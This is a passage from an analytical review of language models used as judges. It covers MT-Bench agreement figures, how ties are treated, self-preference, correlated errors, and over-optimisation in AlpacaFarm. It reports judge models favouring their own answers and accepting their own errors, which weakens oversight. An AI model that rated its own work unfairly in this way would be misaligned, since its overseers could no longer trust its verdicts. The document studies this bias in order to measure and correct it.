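The most often quoted figures, 85% and 81% for first answers without ties, rest on 859 and 479 pairs of verdicts. The difference would be slightly less than two standard errors if all of those pairs were independent, but many share a question or a rater. On the follow-ups, with ties included, people agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them. The results support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but not that it agreed more often.

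GPT-4 could match people more often than they match each other just by being less noisy, so even a real lead over human agreement wouldn't show that it judges better than a person. If people disagreed only because of noise, a noiseless judge with the same preferences would match a single person's vote about 89% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. GPT-4 also judged each pair twice, and verdicts that changed with the order were counted as ties, which the 85% agreement figure excludes.

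Agreement between GPT-4 and people also depends on which models are compared. It rose from about 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. MT-Bench included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant, so some comparisons were easy. Six equally good models would probably have produced agreement closer to 70%.

### What dropping the ties leaves out

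About 70% of the disagreements between GPT-4 and people on first answers involved a tie. The published counts imply that when at least one rater declared a tie, GPT-4 and a person agreed only about a third of the time, and two people agreed a little over a quarter of the time. Removing ties therefore removes most of the difficult cases for both GPT-4 and people.

Leaving out ties can make a weaker judge look almost as good as a stronger one. Zheng and colleagues compared judge models with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 matched people 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties, the figures were 64% and 54%. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict more often when the order of the answers changed, so more of its verdicts became ties. The calculation without ties therefore used only 51% of its comparisons, but 63% of GPT-4's.

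Agreement between GPT-4's direct scores and its direct comparisons also depends heavily on ties. When both formats picked a winner, they picked the same one 97% of the time on first answers. With ties included, they matched only 70% of the time. Direct scoring produces a tie whenever two answers get the same score, even if GPT-4 would prefer one of them in a direct comparison. These results show how much a single model's verdicts can depend on the format, though they don't strictly measure self-agreement because the prompts differ.

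To test the effect of order separately, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first question twice, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time. It favoured the answer shown first in 30% of cases and the one shown second in 5%. The test is deliberately hard because two answers from the same model may be equally good. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time.

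GPT-4's consistency also varied by subject, at 86% for the mathematics and coding comparisons but only 36% for those in the humanities. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its overall consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same. Zheng and colleagues warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. For Claude-v1 the difference was 25%, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models, Zheng and colleagues didn't conclude that the models were biased towards their own answers. GPT-4 might have overrated a style that several models shared, or people might have undervalued some of its better answers.

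### Two later analyses of the same votes

Haldar and Hockenmaier later found that GPT-4 matched the human majority less often than human raters did (0.671 versus 0.827) on the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human verdicts. This seems to contradict the original MT-Bench result.

Most of this gap probably arises because people were compared with a majority that included their own votes. Of the 761 comparisons, 599 had only two human verdicts. If the calculation had left out a rater's own vote, the "majority" on those items would have been the other rater's verdict. People would then have scored about 0.65, the rate at which two people agree when ties are included.

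When two raters agree, both match the majority, because their own votes count toward it. When they disagree, there is no majority, and an even split gives each rater half credit. With 65% agreement, the expected score is 0.65 + 0.35 / 2 = 0.825, almost exactly the reported figure. In the same kind of comparison, with ties, Zheng and colleagues found that people matched the human majority 81% to 83% of the time. GPT-4 doesn't get this advantage because its ratings don't count toward the majority.

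Dropping ties from the human comparison alone would also give a figure near 0.82. But GPT-4's 0.671 is close to the 67% to 68% that Zheng and colleagues found against human majorities with ties included. If Haldar and Hockenmaier treated ties the same way for both, including people's own votes better explains the human figure. Either way, the 16-point gap would not fairly measure how far GPT-4 falls short.

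A smaller gap remains in Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people. Alpha should avoid this problem because it compares verdicts in pairs. Haldar and Hockenmaier's version of alpha counts opposite choices as a larger disagreement than a choice and a tie. In the original data, however, GPT-4 and a person made opposite choices in only about 10% of comparisons, while two people did so in about 13%. The gap may therefore come from the selection of items or from how the new analysis handled GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts.

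The problem in the other analysis is that the two measures treat ties differently. The 85% agreement that Norman and colleagues report leaves out human ties, while their kappa of about 0.48 appears to include them. Correcting the 85% for chance alone would give a kappa of 0.78.

The RewardBench results support this explanation. Each item has one preferred answer, placed first or second at random, so the reference labels include no ties. With two equally common labels, correcting for chance should lower an agreement rate p by 1 − p. GPT-4o's 88.3% agreement should therefore become a kappa of 0.766, and the reported kappa is 0.745. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% should become 0.912, and the reported kappa is 0.898. Chance correction accounts for most of the gap between agreement and kappa on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, it predicts an average gap of about 8 points, but the actual average is 38.6.

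The 21 judges' kappas with the human votes on MT-Bench range from 0.38 to 0.51. If the three labels are equally common, the 63% to 67% agreement between people corresponds to a kappa of 0.45 to 0.51. The best judges of early 2026 thus matched the human votes about as well as people had matched each other in 2023, much as GPT-4 did in the original study.

### How agreement varies with the task and the raters

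MT-Bench tests one kind of judgment against one main group of raters. JUDGE-BENCH, by Bavaresco and colleagues, covers a much wider range, with 20 human-annotated datasets. They tested 11 models and found that agreement with the human annotators varied greatly with the property being judged, the annotators' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Norman and colleagues describe this study as the closest in scale to their own and cite its recommendation to validate a model against human annotations for the specific task before using it as a judge.

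Haldar and Hockenmaier report that expert raters of the SummEval news summaries agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.80 on factual consistency, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. Crowdworkers agreed with each other at about 0.5 on all four qualities rated, but their agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.25. The crowdworkers also used nearly the same spread of scores for every quality, which suggests they weren't distinguishing among the qualities.

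The highest agreement between a judge model and the experts was 0.73, for factual consistency, close to the experts' own 0.80. On fluency, agreement was much lower and sometimes negative, meaning worse than chance. One average over all qualities would hide this difference, and a researcher using only the crowdworkers' scores might conclude that the judges were poor at everything. Narayanan found a similar contrast between experts and crowdworkers in the comparison of two panels described earlier.

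But expertise doesn't always explain why one group agrees more with a model. Zheng and colleagues also voted on MT-Bench answers themselves. On first answers, with ties excluded, GPT-4 matched their votes 92% of the time, while the 58 recruited raters matched them 83% of the time. On follow-ups, the gap narrowed to 88% against 86%. The researchers had written both the questions and GPT-4's instructions, so their criteria may have been closer to GPT-4's.

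Tasks with correct answers can reveal differences between judges that barely show up in preference votes. Norman and colleagues used JudgeBench, another benchmark with a similar name, whose 350 items are labeled by objective correctness. The table gives the kappa for three generations of OpenAI models on each benchmark.

| Judge | MT-Bench (human preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
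| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.46 | 0.61 |

On MT-Bench, judge models' agreement with human votes barely improved over two years. One reason may be that the votes are too noisy for any judge to match them much better. Another is that the benchmarks measure different skills, and a model can get better at spotting errors without getting better at predicting which answer people will like.

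### Unstable preferences as a standard

If people would reverse many of their own choices a few days later, a judge's answer that differs from one of those choices isn't necessarily wrong, and may even be the one the person would usually prefer. For the same reason, some of the judge's matches with human choices are due to chance.

MT-Bench offers direct evidence that some of the human raters' preferences were weak. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or GPT-4 may have talked them out of a sound choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no control group that read an equally fluent argument for the answer GPT-4 had rejected.

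Human raters' inconsistency does not explain all of their disagreement with a model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices. If a person picks their usual favourite with a fixed probability, that rate implies a probability of at most about 0.85, so a judge that always picked that person's usual favourite could match a single choice up to about 85% of the time. This limit is higher than self-agreement because the judge adds no noise. A judge model with access to the stored facts matched only 59.6% of such choices. A model trained on other participants' preferences reached 72.8%, so noise alone does not explain the weaker result.

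The judge models were also substantially more likely than the participants to choose answers that used personal facts. Random inconsistency pulls people's recorded preferences towards an even split, but it can't turn a real majority for one kind of answer into a majority for the other. Under the standard instructions for using personal facts, participants preferred the answer without them slightly more often (42% to 39%, with the rest tied). That margin is small, but if people really shared the judges' strong preference for personal facts, random inconsistency would be unlikely to produce it.

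Unstable votes can also produce a stable average. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the human raters gave the six models similar win rates, though they disagreed about many individual answers. If 60% of people's votes favour one system, the share measured from 1,000 independent votes has a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points. Individual preferences may therefore be a weak check on a judge's verdict about a particular pair, but a good check on which of two systems people prefer overall. Averaging won't correct a mistake that most people share, so the same votes may be a poor standard of factual accuracy.

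How a researcher should treat disagreement depends on its source. Abercrombie and colleagues propose comparing self-agreement with agreement between people:

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is consistent | Different but possibly valid opinions | A straightforward item |
| Each person is inconsistent | An ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work | Rare: shared errors or a change in public attitudes |

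Taking the human majority as correct would be reasonable for straightforward items, but it would erase stable minority opinions on subjective items and give false precision to ambiguous ones. This scheme makes sense in theory, but Abercrombie and colleagues couldn't confirm it. When two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, they agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. The classifications they settled on after discussion also didn't predict how consistent the raters had been. The experiment may have been too limited to detect the pattern, since it had only sixteen raters and used items chosen for disagreement.

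Another response is to keep only the choices that people seem sure about. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on "much better" preferences because the "slightly better" ones were less consistent. This left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which a participant had picked a winner. This filtering probably made the labels more reliable, but like dropping ties on MT-Bench, it also removed many close calls.

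## What happens when a model grades its own writing

GPT-4 gave its own MT-Bench answers a higher win rate than people did. Those answers may have deserved the higher rate, so the difference alone doesn't show bias. To test for self-preference, researchers need another measure of quality, such as human votes, an answer key or automated tests.

### Human votes as a control

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used votes from Chatbot Arena. Their measure of a judge's bias can be written as

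Bias = P(J = own | H = own) − P(J = rival | H = rival)

Here H is the answer that people preferred and J is the one the judge preferred. Each is either the judge's own answer or the rival's. The first term is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer, and the second is how often it agrees when they prefer the rival's. A score of 0 means no bias.

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (42.5%). The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of eight models.

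This formula can make an unbiased judge look biased if its answers are usually better. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose its answers were better in 95% of pairs, and each human vote had a 90% chance of going to the better answer. People would then choose GPT-4's answer 86% of the time, close to the actual 88%. Most votes for the rival would be mistakes, so a perfect judge would agree with only 32% of them, compared with 99% of the votes for GPT-4. The perfect judge's bias score would be 0.67, higher than GPT-4's.

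GPT-4 may still have been biased, but many of the disagreements could have been matters of taste. In one example, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human rater preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own.

### Does recognition cause preference?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries.

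To measure self-recognition, the researchers showed a model two summaries of the same article and asked which one it had written. The score was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, averaged over both orders of the summaries, so guessing would score 0.5. They measured self-preference the same way, but asked which summary was better. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other models with 73.5% accuracy. When shown only one summary at a time, it was strongly biased against labeling any as its own.

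The study had no human ratings of quality, but it found a sign of undeserved preference. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with an average probability of 0.4, at least one score must be too high, because the shares of pairs in which each model's summary is better can't add up to 1.1.

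Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both became more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one dataset also affected results on the other. The models slightly preferred summaries written before the training, so better writing didn't explain the increase in self-preference.

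Greater confidence might explain it, though. Training made the models more confident in their choices between summaries, and both scores are averages of probabilities. If a model gives its own summary a probability of 0.6 on both questions and the log-odds then double, both scores rise to 0.69, even if the model has learned nothing about authorship.

As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line. The researchers took this as evidence that the training procedure hadn't distorted the relationship, but a common cause such as confidence would produce the same pattern.

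Results for individual pairs of summaries were mixed. After training on XSUM, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

In another test, the prompt named the author of each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. This suggests that a visible label can cause a model to prefer a summary, but judges normally see unlabelled text. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial, and acknowledge they didn't control for quality.

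### Preference for familiar text

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because it finds the wording probable. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability the model assigned to token i. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

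All six models that Wataoka and colleagues could test had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on other models' answers. Most of the six also favoured low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than people, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. When perplexity was similar, four of the six treated their own answers much like other models' answers. The researchers couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so it is unknown whether perplexity explains GPT-4's behaviour.

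Later evidence is less favourable to this explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and text length than to perplexity.

Some self-preference would be likely even if neither explanation were right. A model that favors caveats will probably write answers with caveats and then, as a judge, give such answers higher scores. In the earlier formula for a score, r, the model's own reading of a text, tends to be higher for text that the model wrote, and the same is presumably true of people.

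### Separating deserved from undeserved preference

Questions with known answers make it possible to check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven open-weight judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The researchers focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two figures:

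- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was correct.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge and a correct one from the rival in which the judge still chose its own.

Qwen2.5-72B was one of the strongest judges. When it chose its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

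These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Strong judges are therefore fairly accurate overall, even though they are poor at finding their own errors. Suppose a model's answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 96 and in 3 of the other 4. Then about 97% of its picks of its own answer are correct, but it has missed three of its four mistakes.

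Even those missed errors don't prove favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The rival answer stayed the same. Self-preference is then the difference between the two probabilities that the judge votes for the inferior answer:

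Δs = s(own answer, rival) − s(substitute answer, rival)

The table shows some of their results.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for the substitute | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 36% | 35% | 0 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |
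| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The 89.6% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the earlier methods would give a judge that chose at random a score of 50%. The remaining self-preference can still matter, since Qwen2.5-72B's excess of about 20 points would affect many close comparisons.

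GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries, which reverses the finding from 2024. But GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 shares some of GPT-4's preferences, the GPT-4 summaries it rejected may have been unusually poor, which would make GPT-4 appear to judge its own summaries harshly. The samples were also small, with 59 and 104 summaries.

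Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues used the substitute answers as a control and found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned. Reasoning may help a judge find errors in general without making it more impartial.

### Self-preference in current models

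In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Every model answered each question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The answers were unlabelled and in random order. To measure self-preference, the researchers subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven models gave it. The published averages imply the ranks in this table, where 1 is best.

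| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

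Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes everyone else's down and widens the gap. If each judge moves its own answer up by d places, the average gap is 8d/7, so a gap of 1.22 implies a shift of about 1.07 places.

The models' self-preference scores aren't fully comparable, because an answer that other judges already rank highly can't rise much further. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of 2.0, so its score could be at most about 1.0, and it was 0.97.

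Comparing marks instead of ranks can hide self-preference, because a strict judge can give its own answers low marks and other answers even lower ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers.

Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt barely changed the average self-preference. Naming the author of each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding the authors' names is not enough to prevent self-preference. In simulated consultations with patients, the average self-preference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

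Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so we can't tell from the study which judges were right. GPT-5.6 Sol might have detected merits in its answers that the other seven judges missed. But if two judges each rank their own answer above the other's, and one answer is better, one of the judges must be wrong.

By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference overall after accounting for quality and for differences between judges. Ten models rated selections that they and other models had made. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings for itself and for others, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. The judges varied a lot, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges. Choosing material also leaves less room for a recognisable style than writing does.

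### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

The largest effect for a recent model comes from computer code. Pombal and colleagues asked twelve judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

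Shared error could explain much of this without any favouritism. If GPT-5 can detect a bug, it will often avoid it when writing, so the bugs left in its programs are mostly ones it can't detect. Other models' programs contain many bugs that GPT-5 would have avoided. Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, and the ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But they measured difficulty by how well all twelve judges did, so we can't tell which bugs were hard for GPT-5 in particular. A better test would give GPT-5 another model's program with the same bug as its own.

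Roytburg and colleagues ran a similar test using only substitute answers that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent with their main findings. Judges often accept a mistake they would make themselves, even when another model made it.

An example shows why this makes a model a poor check on its own work. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, and gets 80 right. A checker then answers the same questions and accepts the model's answer whenever the two match. The table compares three checkers, each also right 80% of the time.

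| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, repeating 18 of its 20 mistakes | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| A different model, making 6 of the same 20 mistakes | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| A different model with independent errors | 64 | 1.3 | 98% |

In the middle row, we assume that the second model also gets 10 of those 20 questions wrong and picks the same wrong option on 6 of them. The first checker agrees with the writer on 98% of questions, but its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

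### Is a second model an independent check?

Different models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

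Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public explanation. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. Errors in the answer key could also make the models look more alike. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake, and the most accurate models would do this most often.

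Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors distort evaluation by using the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking other models. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the same company as the judge, because the key contained some of their mistakes. It made more accurate models look worse, because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. This is a simplified form of judging, since the judge did not assess the other models' answers itself.

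*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used nine judges to mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. It measured the similarity between two models by applying a version of Cohen's kappa to their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. In this version, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities, and chance agreement is the level expected from two models with the same accuracies as the pair but independent mistakes.

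All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. Some of the difference was deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

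Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These results are correlations, and the researchers point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

The same problem appears with newer judges and larger panels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the decision model Jev. Some of these errors may reflect unstated scoring conventions or disagreement among the human raters. All nine models in Kohli's panel got the same 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs wrong.

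Models' assessments can also agree with one another but differ from people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour. Judge models' ratings tended to match the self-descriptions, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Adding more judge models to a panel would not reveal this difference.

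A second model is still usually a better check than the model that wrote the text, as in the example above. How much better depends on how many errors the two models share, which researchers can measure on a sample with known answers. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model this way.

### Checking an earlier verdict

There is little direct evidence on how well a judge can review its own earlier verdict. The closest studies test whether models correct their own answers or follow evidence they have just listed.

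*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same error either in their own output or in someone else's. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across fourteen open-weight models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. *Self-Correction Bench* also found blind spots of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

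If the findings of these experiments also apply to verdicts, a judge may be more likely to find a mistake in its own verdict when the prompt attributes it to someone else. But the experiments tested solutions to problems, and a doubtful preference between two essays may not contain a clear error.

In one version of Xu's fact-checking experiment, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. On claims that the benchmark labelled "conflicting", GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side 33 times and had listed evidence against it in 23 of those cases. The experiment didn't ask the judges to reconsider their verdicts, so it can't show whether a review would have helped.

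A review improves accuracy only if it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items. If it then reverses half of its wrong verdicts and a tenth of its right ones, it gains 10 and loses 8, and ends up with 82. If it instead reverses a fifth of the right ones, it loses 16 and ends up with 74. How often a judge confirms its verdicts doesn't show whether its accuracy rose or fell. Measuring the change would require items with known answers and a comparison group in which the judge sees the same verdicts attributed to another rater.

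## What a consistent judge can still get wrong

A judge can repeat its errors as reliably as its correct verdicts, so finding the errors takes a test other than repetition. One of the first such tests came from AlpacaFarm, the 2023 project in which Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of crowdworkers. GPT-4 matched people's choices about as often as another person did, yet its choices supported a wrong conclusion about how to train chatbots.

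### Equal agreement, different training results

AlpacaFarm simulates a common way of training a language model on people's preferences. The model writes two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, and a rater picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the rater's choices. It gives each answer a score R such that

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

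The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a rater. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Another method, PPO, adjusts the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

Over-optimisation happens when a method keeps raising the score but the answers get worse. The reward model only approximates what the raters want, and a long enough search will find answers that it scores too highly. For example, it might learn to reward length, because the crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. Picking the best of 16 answers roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. If the search continues past the point where extra length is useful, the score can keep rising while the answers fill up with padding.

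Dubois and colleagues trained models on crowdworkers' labels and, separately, on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. When crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the results, the models' win rate against a reference model rose and then fell as optimisation continued, but when GPT-4 did both, the win rate kept rising. A researcher relying on GPT-4 would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer than it was, and that best-of-n sampling, which here meant picking the best of 1,024 answers, worked much better than PPO. When people supplied the labels and judged the results, PPO won 55% of comparisons with the reference model and best-of-n sampling won 51%.

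The agreement figures gave no sign of this problem. GPT-4 matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. (The paper gives 65% both for the single prompt and for a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Its best single prompt reached 68%.)

The difference was in variability, which Dubois and colleagues measured by collecting several verdicts on the same pair of answers and counting how often one differed from the majority of three others.

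| Source of the verdicts | Variability |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated annotators | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

The crowdworkers' verdicts came from different people, so their 0.35 combines disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency. It is also almost the same measurement as the 66% agreement, since someone who differs from the majority 35% of the time agrees with it 65% of the time. GPT-4 missed the human majority about as often, but it differed from its own majority only 10% of the time. Asking it again would usually have produced the same labels, including the ones that people disagreed with. (GPT-4 ran at temperature zero, so the remaining 0.10 may come from the random order of the answers or from the other pairs in the same prompt.)

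Despite its consistency, GPT-4 matched the majority 65% of the time, no more often than a crowdworker did. This could mean that it often preferred the less popular answer, or that it did about as well as any judge could, depending on how evenly disagreement was spread across the pairs. If every pair were equally hard, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match the majority of three raters about 83% of the time. But if people were unanimous on about a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same judge would match only 66%.

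Dubois and colleagues suspected that over-optimisation did not appear because GPT-4's labels varied too little. The labels followed a nearly fixed rule, which a reward model could learn easily. Because GPT-4 also judged the finished models by that rule, a reward model that had learned it well had few errors for the trained models to exploit. Crowdworkers' labels were harder to learn from, so the reward model made more mistakes.

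To test this, they made the simulated labels more variable. Over-optimisation returned when they combined the 13 annotators with the flipped labels. Using the 13 annotators alone didn't bring it back, but flipping the labels of the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to.

This shows that label noise can produce over-optimisation, but it is weaker evidence that noise is the main cause when people do the labelling. Dubois and colleagues tried several noise rates and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced the effect, so it isn't an independent estimate of crowdworkers' inconsistency. The resulting labels also varied more than the crowdworkers' own.

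Even so, the noisy simulation worked as intended. Its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on human feedback, or 0.94 without the systems that the researchers hadn't trained.

### Judges that repeat the same bias

A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect self-agreement. In their 2026 study, Norman and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by showing the answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict changed. They measured self-agreement separately, by running the same prompts three to five times and calculating Krippendorff's alpha. The study collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, which ran at temperature zero with reasoning switched off or limited where possible.

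| Judge | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdict changed with order, MT-Bench | Verdict changed with order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
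| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest self-agreement and the strongest position bias. Its verdict almost never changed when the prompt stayed the same, so the order of the answers must account for nearly all of the 18.9%. On JudgeBench, Qwen's self-agreement was about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's (0.979 against 0.974), but its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.29, compared with 0.88 for Opus.

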